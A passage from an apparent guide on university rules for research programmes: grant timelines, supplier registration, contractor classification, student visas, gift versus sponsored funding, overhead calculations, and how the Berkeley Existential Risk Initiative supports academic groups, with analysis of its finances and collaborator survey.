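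This timetable also works only if staff are already in place to mark the applications. In 2025, ERA closed its staff applications on 29 September, planned to make offers by 13 October and wanted most of its new staff to start on 1 November. ERA admitted that the deadline was tight but said the start date was flexible. A research manager with a three-month notice period would have struggled to start on time. When a grant comes late, organisers may have to hire from people who are between jobs, or mark hundreds of applications themselves.

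The Cambridge grants have sometimes come close to the application deadline. Open Philanthropy dates its support for the 2022 programme to March, and applications closed on 3 April. The 2023 grant was dated January, almost six months before the fellowship began, but ERA still concluded that it should have recruited earlier to ease the pressure on visas and travel. Good Ventures dates the 2024 grant to January, while Open Philanthropy later referred to it as April support. Applications closed on 5 April that year, so if the grant was only settled in April, ERA had been taking applications before the money was confirmed.

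ERA (2026) closed applications for its January 2027 programme 18 weeks before the first day. To keep the same interval before a 1 July start, an organiser would have to close applications in late February and open them at the start of that month. The research managers would need to be in place by then, so the funder would have to decide on the grant by about the start of January. Applying for the grant in the previous summer or early autumn would leave some room for delay.

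A two-year grant would remove the problem every second year. Otherwise, organisers can open applications before the funding decision if they tell applicants that places depend on it. They can also use money left over from the previous summer to hire the first research manager. In the sample budget, six months of a manager's time costs about £39,400 including employer's costs, slightly more than the reserve.

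## University rules that slow the work, and what they are for

When a university holds a programme's grant, organisers must follow its rules on buying, hiring and travel to spend the money. BERI exists largely because researchers found such rules slow. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, by BERI's sawyer (2022), lists tasks the charity could do for researchers more easily than their own universities could, such as hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, paying for monthly software subscriptions, paying contractors in other countries, or buying from a supplier that the university didn't support. A different rule hinders each task, and most of these rules protect someone, though often not the person they delay.

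### New suppliers and software subscriptions

Stanford cannot pay a company that has no active record in its supplier database. According to the university's *Supplier Query and Request*, staff need this record before they can submit a contract, an order or a direct payment request. If SERI wanted to use a caterer that had never worked for Stanford, someone would have to request a record and then wait for the caterer to supply its tax details.

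The checks are there to stop fraud and keep the university within the law. UC Merced, a campus of the University of California, reviews each new supplier's tax position and checks whether the supplier is on a list of companies barred from public contracts. UNT System's *Supplier Management*, which covers the University of North Texas, says that confirming a supplier's details before paying reduces the risk of fraud. Without this step, the university could pay a criminal who sent an organiser an invoice in a caterer's name with a different bank account on it.

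The university's part of registering a supplier is fairly quick. UC Merced says it normally reviews a request within one to three business days, then emails the supplier a link to register. UC Santa Cruz says it routinely finishes within five working days of receiving the completed form, but warns that busy periods take longer. A supplier that answers promptly should therefore be ready in a week or two, but one that ignores the email for two weeks will delay the process.

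An organiser can avoid most of the delay by listing in March everything the programme will need in July. Stanford University's *Setting Up a New Supplier, Independent Contractor, or Visitor* also advises staff to look for ways to buy without creating a new supplier record, such as hiring a caterer the university already uses. Visiting speakers are easier to pay than caterers because Stanford handles their fees and travel costs through a separate system that doesn't require one.

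A software subscription may cost only $20 a month, but the university's supplier rules still apply to the company that sells it. Someone with authority may also have to accept the company's terms, and the charge recurs every month. A university credit card is often the simplest way to pay, if the university allows its use for software. The UNT System, for instance, exempts card purchases from supplier registration. Fellows who pay with their own cards have to claim the money back each month, and the programme may lose access to its files when they leave.

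### A research assistant in two days

The obvious shortcut is to pay the assistant as an independent contractor, who sends an invoice and never joins the payroll. In California this is usually illegal. As Stanford University's *Independent Contractors* explains, the law treats a worker as an employee unless the university can show all three of the following:

- The worker decides how, when and where to do the work.
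- The work is outside the university's usual business.
- The worker already runs an independent business of the same kind.

A graphic designer who has other clients and makes a poster for a symposium would probably pass, but a student who spends July reading papers for a professor would almost certainly fail, because the professor directs the work, research is what universities do, and few students run a research business.

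Stanford's purchasing staff review a signed checklist for each contractor. If an employee is wrongly classed as a contractor, the university can be fined and may also owe the worker unpaid wages, overtime, health insurance and punitive damages. The rule mainly protects the worker, who would otherwise lose pay and insurance, perhaps without knowing it. Stanford also bars its employees from becoming contractors until 12 months after they leave, so an organiser can't bring back last year's coordinator as a contractor for a month.

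The assistant therefore has to go on the payroll. The university must set up tax payments and confirm that the person may work in the country, and for many posts it will want to advertise and consider more than one candidate. An open competition makes it harder for a professor to give the job to a friend's child. It also makes hiring at two days' notice unrealistic, unless the university already employs the person.

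For most programmes, the best solution is to put students on the payroll. An organiser could ask the department in spring to appoint three or four students to hourly posts, then give them work as projects need it. Stanford University's *Rates* (2021) shows that this costs less during term, because the university adds no benefits charge to registered undergraduates' wages. A student who is not registered for the summer counts as a temporary employee, and in the year to August 2026 Stanford added 8.3% to such wages, or $415 on a $5,000 job.

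Slow hiring can also take up students' time. In 2017, a student about to begin a doctorate was looking after the website of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. BERI then lent the centre a developer while it was still trying to hire its own through the university. The student reported that the developer usually made changes on the day someone asked for them, which left more time for learning about AI safety.

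### Paying contractors abroad

A copy editor in Kenya with several clients may well qualify as a contractor, but the university still has to set up the payment. According to Stanford University's *Complete a Request for Confidential Information*, foreign individuals and companies must enter their tax details in an online portal before Stanford can pay them. Stanford usually also wants a written agreement signed by its purchasing office. It does not allow most contractors to be paid through expense claims, so the organiser can't avoid these steps by asking the editor to start now and claim the money as an expense.

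If the editor came to the United States to do the work, the university would also have to consider immigration law. Under the University of Pennsylvania's *Procurement and Reporting of Independent Contractors*, the tax and payroll office checks whether a foreign contractor who will work in the country has permission to do so. Penn also wants staff to decide whether someone is a contractor or an employee before promising any work. Organisers at any university should do the same, since a contractor who finishes a job without a valid agreement may wait a long time to be paid.

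### Travel and meals

Universities often expect travellers to pay for their own trips and claim the cost back with receipts. This prevents staff from charging a holiday to a grant, and it gives the tax authorities evidence that the payment wasn't disguised salary. A professor can easily wait a month to get $600 back, but a student may not be able to buy the ticket at all. An organiser should therefore ask whether the university can book and pay for fellows' flights directly.

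Some travel checks are more trouble than they are worth. Purdue University reported in *Efforts by business operations, research and partnerships work to streamline research administration* (2022) that it had stopped requiring cost comparisons for travel and had given a central team the job of processing claims. The change was part of a wider effort to reduce the time researchers spend on administration. Purdue said that travellers now got their money back sooner, but gave no figures. Organisers who want a rule changed could cite this example, since Purdue still checks claims but has moved much of the work away from the traveller.

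A finance office will usually understand a lunch for 30 people at a symposium, but it may ask why the same ten students need lunch every day for ten weeks. If the programme promises free meals, the organiser should include them, and explain their purpose, in the budget the funder approves. The organiser can then place a standing order with an approved caterer instead of filing 50 separate claims.

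### Foreign students and the hours they may work

A student visa limits paid work, and the university cannot waive the limit. Most foreign students in the United States hold an F-1 visa, which lets them work on campus for up to 20 hours a week in term and full-time in the holidays. Paid work off campus requires separate permission. One common form, curricular practical training, covers only work that is part of the student's degree, and students normally qualify only after a full academic year. A foreign student at Stanford can work full-time on campus in July fairly easily, but would need to plan well ahead for a paid summer job at a non-profit in Berkeley.

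Britain also generally limits foreign students on degree courses to 20 hours of work a week in term and lets them work full-time in the vacation. Master's students often have no summer vacation for this purpose, because they are writing their dissertations. Foreign students at British universities can't do ERA's January to March fellowship full-time alongside their studies if it counts as work, and those who suspend their course to take part will usually lose their student visa. They would probably need a different visa, perhaps sponsored by ERA.

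Officials judge whether a fellowship is work by what the fellow does, even if the payment is called a stipend. A fellow who carries out tasks assigned by a professor looks much like an employee. The student has more to lose than the organiser, since unauthorised work can end the student's right to stay in the country. Organisers should send a description of the fellowship to the university's international student office before they advertise, and ask successful applicants about their visas as soon as they accept.

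### Gift or sponsored grant

Before any of this money can be spent, the university has to accept it and decide whether it is a gift or a sponsored grant. Stanford University's *Gift Acceptance and Processing* (2021) defines a gift as something of value from a donor who expects nothing significant in return except recognition. With a sponsored grant, which Stanford calls a sponsored project, the funder pays for a particular piece of work, and the university promises to do it and account for the money.

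The main differences at Stanford come from the university's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022).

| | Gift | Sponsored grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the university promises | To use the money for the donor's stated purpose | To carry out a specified plan of work |
| Budget | A general description is enough | Usually line by line; some spending may need the funder's approval |
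| Reports | Progress reports and a summary of spending | Regular financial reports, and sometimes an audit |
| Money left at the end | Stays with the university for the same purpose | Usually goes back to the funder |
| University's charge | A fixed infrastructure charge, 8% in 2025 | The full overhead rate, unless Stanford waives it |

The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) forbids staff to mislabel money to avoid a charge, so an organiser can't simply choose the label that costs less. The rule exists because a public university has a legal duty to handle funds consistently. The funder's name for the payment doesn't affect its classification, since private foundations use the word "grant" for almost everything they give. A funder's refusal to pay overhead doesn't affect it either.

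The University of California always treats money as a sponsored award if it comes from the federal government, if the university will test the funder's own products, or if the funder receives rights over the results or controls their publication. Otherwise, staff weigh the terms together. A fixed end date, a required detailed spending report and a duty to return unspent money all suggest a sponsored award, but a request for a short account of how the summer went does not.

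Suppose a foundation offers $80,000 for ten student stipends. If it awards the money to ten named students, Stanford treats it as student aid and charges no overhead. If it gives the money to Stanford for research training and lets Stanford choose the students, Stanford treats it as a training grant, a kind of sponsored project. Most fellowship organisers would want the second arrangement, because they rarely know who the fellows will be when they apply for funding. They should expect the extra paperwork of a sponsored project even when the donor thinks of the money as a simple donation.

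The label also affects what happens if plans change. Stanford must use a restricted gift as the donor specified, and needs the donor's approval or a court's permission to use it for anything else. A gift "for a ten-week summer fellowship in 2027" could be hard to use if the director falls ill and the programme moves to 2028. A gift to train students in research on catastrophic risks would allow more flexibility. With a sponsored grant, the organiser can usually ask the funder for an extension, but may have to return the money if the funder refuses.

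Students and professors can't accept the money themselves, because only authorised officials may sign for it. This prevents a donor from making a private arrangement with one laboratory. The University of California asks its campuses to classify money promptly but sets no number of days, so it helps for the organiser to show the office a draft of the funder's letter before anyone signs it. Stanford has standard letters for simple gifts from foundations, which can save a round of negotiation. UC Berkeley's *Gift Fund Minima* sets a minimum of $25,000 for a new fund, so a donor with $5,000 for a reading group would have to give it through an existing one.

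### How overhead changes the size of a grant

Overhead pays for things a project uses but can't easily list in its own budget. At Stanford these include buildings, electricity, libraries, student services and the offices that handle grants. SERI would find it expensive to rent nearby working space for its fellows.

Let D be a project's direct costs, such as salaries and supplies, and let r be the overhead rate. If the rate applies to all the direct costs, the funder pays

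D + rD = D(1 + r).

With direct costs of $100,000 and an indirect cost rate of 50%, the funder pays $150,000. A third of that total goes to overhead, according to the University of California's *Calculating Indirect Cost Recovery*, though people often assume that a 50% rate takes half. At a rate of r, the share is r ÷ (1 + r).

The rate usually applies to only part of the direct costs. If that part is B, the funder pays D + rB. The US government's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Modified Total Direct Cost (MTDC)* (2017), leaves out equipment, building work, patient care, rent, tuition, scholarships, fellowships and participant support, such as stipends and travel for people who attend a training programme. If the university passes part of the money to another organisation, that payment counts only up to a set limit. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Facilities and Administrative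 Cost Rates* has set this limit at $50,000 since July 2026, and excludes equipment only if an item costs at least $10,000. Overhead therefore applies to a laptop but may not apply to a large computing server.

A fellowship for ten students might have direct costs of $200,000, made up of $80,000 for stipends, $90,000 for staff, and $30,000 for speakers, software and supplies. The stipends are excluded, so B is $120,000. Stanford charged 54% on campus research in the year to August 2026 and 42.2% on teaching projects. Lawrence Hall of Science's *Contracts & Grants* gives UC Berkeley's research rate as 60.5%. That is also the last Berkeley rate listed in the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025), which explains that an expired rate continues provisionally until the university and the government agree on a new one.

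Private funders often pay less towards indirect costs. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities no more than 10% of total direct costs. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets a charge of 10.5% on research gifts and 5% on other gifts, including those for student fellowships. Berkeley deducts this charge from the gift, so a donor who wants $200,000 to reach the programme must give about $223,464 for research or $210,526 for a student fellowship.

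| How the university treats the money | University's charge | Funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant to UC Berkeley, 60.5% of $120,000 | $72,600 | $272,600 |
| Research grant to Stanford, 54% of $120,000 | $64,800 | $264,800 |
| Teaching grant to Stanford, 42.2% of $120,000 | $50,640 | $250,640 |
| Research gift to UC Berkeley, 10.5% of the gift | $23,464 | $223,464 |
| Grant at Coefficient Giving's cap, 10% of $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
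| Fellowship gift to UC Berkeley, 5% of the gift | $10,526 | $210,526 |

Whether the university treats the money as a gift or a grant can change the price by more than $60,000 when the funder pays the full rate. The difference is much smaller when the rate is capped, and a research gift to Berkeley would cost slightly more than a capped grant. For an organiser with money from Coefficient Giving, the main benefit of the university accepting it as a gift would therefore be less paperwork.

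Whether the programme pays its fellows stipends or wages can matter more. If Stanford paid the same $80,000 as wages to students who weren't registered for the summer, it would add 8.3% for benefits and then charge overhead on the whole amount, bringing the total to about $133,400 at the full research rate. Organisers shouldn't choose stipends only to avoid this cost, because employment law decides whether the fellows are workers, but they should find out whether it treats them as workers before writing the budget.

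### When the funder caps overhead

Coefficient Giving caps a university's overhead at 10% of the grant's other costs, which allows at most about $9,090 within a $100,000 grant. Applicants can easily misread the cap as 10% of the whole award, which is what some other foundations allow. Coefficient Giving would reject a $100,000 budget that included $10,000 of overhead, because that is about 11% of the remaining $90,000. It also bars a university from charging overhead on money that it passes on to another organisation.

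At Stanford, the full rate on the sample fellowship would bring in $64,800, while the cap would allow only $20,000. Stanford would have to waive the $44,800 difference or turn down the grant. The university wouldn't necessarily lose that much, because a ten-student programme may add little to the cost of a library or an administrative office. But the programme would use some staff time and space that other income has to pay for.

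Some universities have become less willing to make up the difference. Since November 2025, Harvard University's *Indirect Costs* has required foundation grants to its arts and sciences faculty to include at least 15% for indirect costs on everything except capital equipment. For the sample programme, that would be $30,000, or $10,000 more than Coefficient Giving allows as overhead. Harvard will still accept the grant if the project covers the shortfall another way, for example by charging part of a professor's salary to the grant. An organiser should ask about such a minimum before applying, because it may be too late to add a salary afterwards.

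Government funders pay considerably more. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* sets a rate of 62% for most federal research on campus from July 2026. The State of California has paid its public universities 40% since the same month, according to UCLA's *Facilities and Administrative*. Federal rates have been under political pressure, but in August 2026 *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language*, from the public university association APLU, listed a House bill that would keep negotiated rates at three federal agencies. The bill still needed a vote by the full House.

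### The universities' case

Universities have a good answer to the complaint that overhead is padding. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), published by the NEA, the largest US teachers' union, notes that the government has limited the administrative part of the overhead rate to 26% since the 1990s, while the cost of complying with research rules has grown. Under that limit, more than half of Stanford's 54% rate must be for buildings and other facilities. Universities also pay for a good deal of academic research themselves, as its second-largest funder after the federal government. The union represents university staff and has an interest in the outcome, but the limit is a matter of public record.

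The fairness argument is stronger still. Hiring an assistant in two days for a donor's programme would mean skipping a procedure that the malaria researchers down the corridor have to follow. If the purchasing office deals with the programme's caterer first, someone else's order waits. The people who would benefit from an exception often already have a generous funder. Open hiring matters particularly in such a closely connected field, because an unadvertised post would probably go to someone the organisers already know.

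Universities have a weaker case for procedures that take time but give little protection, as Purdue evidently concluded about its travel comparisons. sawyer thought existential-risk researchers were unlikely to face more bureaucracy than people who work on animal welfare or global poverty. If so, initiatives have little claim to special treatment but good reason to join other departments in asking for faster service. A shorter supplier form or a central travel desk would help everyone, and the university would not have to decide whose research is most urgent.

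Relations with the administration can also break down completely. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after a long conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Most disputes are much smaller, and an organiser can often prevent them by meeting the department's finance and personnel staff before the first grant arrives. These staff know which requests take a month rather than a day, and they are more likely to help with a real emergency if the programme rarely makes urgent requests.

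An outside charity can do some of the same tasks faster because it has fewer internal procedures, but it still has to obey employment, tax and immigration law. For example, a research assistant who is legally an employee at Stanford does not become a contractor just because a charity pays the invoice.

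## How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports university groups from outside

In 2017, as one of its first jobs, BERI supplied an event coordinator for a workshop held by UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The workshop ran partly outside office hours, and Gianna Kone, a Berkeley administrator who worked with the centre, told BERI that the coordinator "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone hoped BERI would get to know Berkeley's contacts and policies well enough to fill such gaps regularly.

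BERI planned to help university groups with many kinds of task. Its 2017 proposal listed a machine-learning engineer, a typesetter for papers, an illustrator, and a generalist who could look for a design firm or a comfortable desk. Doctoral students can do most of these jobs, but they get little credit for them because academic careers depend on publications. A contractor who wants to work in industry has more to gain from finishing useful software.

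The initiative's first funding came from people who knew its founder, Andrew Critch. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000, and it gave $14,838, all it had. Two other sources supplied the rest, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017). The fund's manager knew Critch, thought the idea made sense, and expected to be able to tell within a year or two whether the grant had helped. The manager also admitted not having checked much whether someone else would have provided the money.

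BERI then asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to cover a year and a half, with $162,490 for its core staff and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. It could have used another $245,810 for more contractors, but Open Philanthropy recommended the original $403,890 in July 2017, reasoning that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support.

BERI usually tried new contractors on small projects for about two months before offering them larger ones. It budgeted for several trials per role because it expected to need a few attempts to find someone capable and reliable. This is an advantage over a university, which may spend two months on hiring alone. The contractors bear part of the risk, since those who turn down other work for a trial may have none when it ends. BERI wanted its funding in advance partly so that it could promise good contractors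 at least a year of work.

### From application to payment

Research groups and individual academics start by applying to BERI. In *BERI is seeking new collaborators*, Sawyer Bernath (2022), posting as sawyer, invited people with "longtermist" projects to apply between 17 May and 26 June. In its 2023 call for trial collaborators, BERI instead invited academics whose research fitted its mission. The newer wording is easier to accept for a scientist who works on pandemics but has no view on the ethics of the far future.

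BERI then decides whether the work fits. In 2017 its director also consulted advisers and vetted each task for how much it would matter and whether somebody else could do it. A director could hardly do that today for every software subscription, so BERI probably does its main check when it admits the group.

The next step is to find the money. BERI can use its general donations for small things, but donors also give it money for particular groups. For example, BERI received three grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation: $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory, $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The last grant, at $10,000 a year, would hardly justify much negotiation with a university's grants office.

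After that, a member of the group can ask BERI for what the group needs. BERI buys the laptop, food or software in its own name, so the university doesn't have to register the supplier. Researchers can charge taxis to BERI's Uber account instead of paying first and waiting for a refund.

BERI also hires staff to support university researchers. In April 2026 it advertised for a part-time assistant to Jaime Fernández Fisac, who runs the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton, to help with the lab's research operations, publications and outreach. The job was for 10 hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, initially for six months, or $9,100 to $13,000 in total before any employer's costs. BERI expected to extend it if the fundraising succeeded. This arrangement gets a professor help sooner than hiring through the university, but the assistant's job may depend on further donations.

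### Services, funds, employment and sponsorship

A university laboratory that gets a free laptop from BERI is in a very different legal position from a project that exists only through BERI, though people often call both kinds of support fiscal sponsorship.

| Kind of support | What BERI does | Where the money comes from | What stays with the group or university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free services | Gives advice, runs a hiring round, books or buys things | BERI's general donations cover its staff time | Everything except the task itself |
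| Flexible funds | Holds money for the group and spends it when the group asks | A donor's gift or grant to BERI for that group | Choice of research; the group's other budgets |
| Employment of staff | Hires a person who works with the group, and runs the payroll | Usually money given for that group or post | Day-to-day direction of the research |
| Full fiscal sponsorship | Acts as the project's legal body for contracts, staff, money and tax returns | Grants and donations to BERI for the project | Leadership of the project, within BERI's rules |

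Full sponsorship suits a project without a university or charity of its own. BERI offers it, as does another charity in the field, Convergence Analysis, which sponsors a handful of outside teams, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. A university group already has the university as its legal body for most things, so it uses BERI for only some of its spending. The university still employs the professor, admits the students and owns the building.

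The most expensive category is staff. Open Philanthropy reports that it gave BERI a further $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for CHAI after professors and students said the centre could make more progress with engineering help. In 2023 BERI had two full-time machine-learning engineers and a senior policy analyst, all of whom earned more than its director. Elizabeth Cooper (2024) explained in *BERI is Hiring* that nearly all of BERI's employees and contractors work inside the groups it supports and play no part in running the charity.

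The services are free to university groups, but donors pay for BERI's staff. BERI reported management costs of $742,769 on its tax return for 2023, of which $389,745 was grant money that it returned. The remaining $353,000 was about 5% of its spending. That share is well below a university's overhead, though a group that employs an engineer through BERI still uses university buildings that someone else pays for.

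### The route of SERI's summer stipends

In 2021, SERI used BERI for one part of its budget, the summer fellows' stipends. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for them, which went to BERI rather than Stanford. Open Philanthropy's note dates the recommendation to March, but Good Ventures, the foundation connected with it, lists the award under May. If BERI had to wait until May, it had only a few weeks to prepare the first payments.

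With a grant of this kind, the duties would normally be divided as follows.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Decide on the amount and purpose; send the money to BERI |
| BERI | Hold the money; check that payments fit the purpose; pay the fellows; account to the funder and the tax authorities |
| SERI | Choose the fellows; find their mentors; tell BERI whom to pay |
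| Stanford | Answer for its own staff, students and buildings |
| Fellows | Do the research; declare the stipend for tax; keep to the conditions of their visas |

If a fellow left in the fourth week, SERI would tell BERI, which would stop the next payment and keep the money for another stipend, or return it if the grant's terms required that. Fellows would go to SERI with complaints about a mentor and to BERI about missing payments, so organisers who split a programme this way should give fellows both contacts before the first day.

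The grant can't have been the fellowship's only funding unless many fellows received little or nothing. At SERI's 2020 rate of $7,500, it would have paid for 28 stipends, but the student organiser Kuhan Jeyapragasan counted 70 people in the 2021 programme, which would have left $3,000 each. SERI had other funds at BERI. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021. The EA Forum lists only $125,000 from that fund to SERI, so its total may leave out money that BERI held on SERI's behalf.

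Avoiding overhead was probably a minor reason for this route. Stanford excludes stipends when it calculates overhead on a grant, and its 8% charge on a gift would have been $16,800. BERI would have been more useful for paying fellows from outside Stanford, whom SERI still admitted then. Each of them might otherwise have needed a separate arrangement with the university.

A fellow from outside Stanford whose stipend came from BERI might have no formal connection with the university, and so no library account, insurance or access to the procedures that protect its students. SERI has since restricted the fellowship to current Stanford students, which largely removes this problem.

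### The grants programme that BERI gave up

In its early years BERI also gave money to other organisations. This accounts for some odd figures in its tax returns, which show that in 2017 it took in over twelve times as much as it spent.

| Year | Income, $ million | Spending, $ million | Net assets at year end, $ million | University groups supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.28 | 0.67 | 7.61 | |
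| 2018 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 5.44 | |
| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 | 2.86 | |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 2.00 | |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 | 14 (January 2022) |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 | 5.80 | 22 (July) |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 | 6.12 | 37 (January 2024) |
| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 | 4.31 | |

Tallinn's donations paid for the grants to organisations and probably made up much of BERI's 2017 income. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand this grantmaking to other teams (Griffes, 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*). Critch was to oversee the handover and would probably continue advising Tallinn. BERI left open whether it would repeat its autumn 2018 competition for individual grants, but it kept the smaller grants it made in its work with particular groups.

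One successor to BERI's grants programme was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million from the programme and expected to help distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. BERI's grants to other organisations came to $5.92 million from 2018 to 2022, according to Intellispect, a database of charity filings. The end of the grants programme therefore probably explains most of the fall in BERI's spending between 2018 and 2021, when its work for universities was growing.

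Open Philanthropy encouraged that growth with $150,000 of general support intended for establishing new collaborations. BERI then opened its free services to a wider set of university groups. At that point, BERI said it had given over $1 million in administrative and operational support since 2017. The figure rose to over $4 million by May 2022 and over $6 million by July 2023. BERI now reports a total of more than $33 million, but this covers all its programme spending and presumably includes the old grants to other charities, so comparing it with the earlier figures would overstate how fast BERI's support for universities grew.

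Spending jumped in 2023, but more than half of that year's total, $3.72 million, went on MATS, the AI safety training programme, which was then a BERI project. BERI was also taking on many more groups. In January 2024 it wrote that it had added twice as many collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year.

### What the latest figures count

In April 2026 BERI announced that it supported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. That figure may not be comparable with the 37 university groups it supported in January 2024, because it seems to include fiscally sponsored projects outside universities. BERI's home page has also used "over 115" for past and present groups and projects combined, while a counter on the same page shows 150. BERI has clearly grown a great deal, but the number of groups it is helping at any one time could be well below 115.

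The other headline figure came from *Coming Up for Air*, BERI's first blog post in nearly two years. BERI wrote in its summary of the post that it had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025". This could mean that BERI gave the money away, received it, or spent it on the groups it supports.

The first reading, that BERI gave away $8.26 million in 2025, is unlikely because its grants would have had to grow almost tenfold in two years. In 2023 it paid out $847,312 in grants, about an eighth of its spending, and most of the rest went on travel, pay, contractors and offices.

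The $8.26 million would fit much better as grants received. BERI took in $6.87 million in contributions in 2023, and its total income for 2024 was $5.76 million. Income of $8.26 million would be a 43% rise in one year, which is large but smaller than the rise in 2022. Funders may also have promised some of the money for later years.

The $8.26 million is most probably the amount funders awarded BERI. Total spending is harder to rule out, since $8.26 million would be only 9% more than BERI spent in 2024. But BERI had already spent $31.2 million by the end of that year, including management costs, so another $8.26 million would bring the total to $39.5 million. Even after a generous deduction for management, that is noticeably above the $33 million on the home page.

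BERI's tax return for 2025 should show whether the $8.26 million is money it received or money it gave out, because the return lists contributions received and grants paid separately. In November 2026 Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, was still using the 2024 return. Until the 2025 return is available, the figure can't safely be quoted as money that BERI gave to researchers.

### What the researchers reported

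The best evidence that BERI helps comes from a survey it ran in January 2022. BERI sent it to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 anonymous answers. On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped with would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort on their part. They thought BERI had made 1% of the projects slower or more difficult.

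If the first two groups don't overlap, about one project in ten would have gone just as well without BERI. That is impressive for a charity then run by one person. The comments fit these figures. One respondent doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI, and others said it was fast and simple to deal with. A critic said that BERI's advice was good 90% of the time but that they should sometimes have followed their own intuition instead. Another respondent had lost BERI's support after changing jobs and would have liked it to continue.

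The survey result is probably too favourable to BERI. BERI ran the survey, and the respondents were receiving free help that they would want to keep. BERI deliberately chose 58 people it had helped recently, 47 of them in 2021, so anyone who had tried BERI once and gone back to the university's own staff was less likely to be included. Thirty people didn't answer, and those who had got little from BERI had less reason to. If all 30 would have said that none of their projects depended on BERI, the 35% would fall to 17%.

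Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A professor who remembers a miserable month with the purchasing office may conclude that a project would have failed, but people often find another way when they have to, perhaps by borrowing a colleague's assistant or waiting until the next term.

The averages give each person equal weight, as BERI acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose one respondent had a single project, which depended entirely on BERI, and another had 20 projects, of which two did. Their answers would average 55% (100% and 10%), but only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, would have needed BERI. The average could just as well understate the share of projects that needed BERI, if the busiest groups were also the most dependent.

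The 1% is the weakest of the three figures. Only 23 people answered that question, and 22 of them said that BERI had never slowed anything down. The other said 20%, which makes the average just under 1%, and it would have doubled if one more of them had said the same.

BERI could run a better test using the log it planned in the 2017 proposal, which was to record every request and the reasons for accepting or refusing it. When researchers made a request, BERI could also ask what they would do if it refused, so that their predictions wouldn't be altered by memory. An outsider could follow up the refused requests after six months to see how many of the tasks had been done, how long they took and who did them. The comparison would still be imperfect, because refused requests may be less important than accepted ones.

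BERI could use its annual calls for a stronger test. When it has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose by lot among the borderline ones and, a year later, compare how many hours researchers in the accepted and rejected groups spent on administration. With only ten groups on each side, the test would detect only a large difference, but the survey implies one. BERI has always been reluctant to burden researchers with measurement, and the test would take time from groups it had turned away, but it could pay them for the hour.

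BERI surveyed its collaborators again in 2024, when it supported many more groups. The two surveys may not be directly comparable if BERI chose the recipients differently.

### Who counts as an employee

BERI's speed depends partly on contractors, and using them is also how it could most easily break the law. Its original proposal described the machine-learning engineer, the Python developer and the event coordinator as contract positions. An engineer who works for months on a professor's research, under the professor's direction, would probably count as an employee under California's current test. The two-month trial is just as risky, because someone hired for a short time can still be an employee.

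BERI seems to have become more careful. By 2023 its engineers were employees, part of a staff of 30. In its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, BERI listed California's AB 5, the law that contains the test, among the things a new deputy should learn. It also mentioned employers of record, which are companies that formally employ someone in a country where the real employer has no office.

There are many such decisions to make, however. In 2023 BERI spent about $858,000 on outside services for its programmes and reported 33 people working for it abroad, 28 of them in Europe. Someone had to decide each person's employment status under local law. An organiser who sends BERI a student to pay should say honestly who will set the hours and direct the work, and should not ask for a contractor arrangement just because an invoice is quicker.

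### Conflicts of interest

The people who run, fund and use BERI know one another well. Critch founded BERI, directed it, distributed Tallinn's donations through it and still chaired its board in 2023. Critch was also one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two listed advisers while BERI was getting much of its money through that fund's rounds. Bernath, who then ran BERI and sat on its board, stayed out of the fund's decisions because taking part would have been a major conflict of interest.

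Moving the grants programme out of BERI reduced the problem of a charity applying for the same donor money it hands out, but the same few people continued to appear on both sides. Bernath is now BERI's secretary and, according to Bernath's EA Forum profile, also sits on the boards of SecureBio and FAR.AI, which work on biosecurity and AI safety. Such links are common in a small field and don't show that anyone behaved badly, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a group got support on its merits.

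BERI has some safeguards. Its *Transparency* page has its bylaws, which include a conflict-of-interest policy, and audited accounts for most years. People can take complaints about harassment or discrimination anonymously to a mediator who isn't employed by BERI. But BERI names only the donors who have given permission and combines the rest into a total, so readers can't see every possible conflict of interest. The board is also small. In 2023 it had three voting members, including the paid executive director, and BERI reported no formal review of the director's pay in its tax return for that year.

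Conflicts of interest can also arise inside a research group. A professor might want BERI to hire a former student or buy software from a friend's company. A university would usually make the professor declare the connection. BERI lists self-dealing policies among the subjects its deputy should know, but it depends on somebody telling it about the connection. It could ask every collaborator to briefly declare such connections once a year and whenever they propose a particular person for a job.

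### Spending that the university doesn't see

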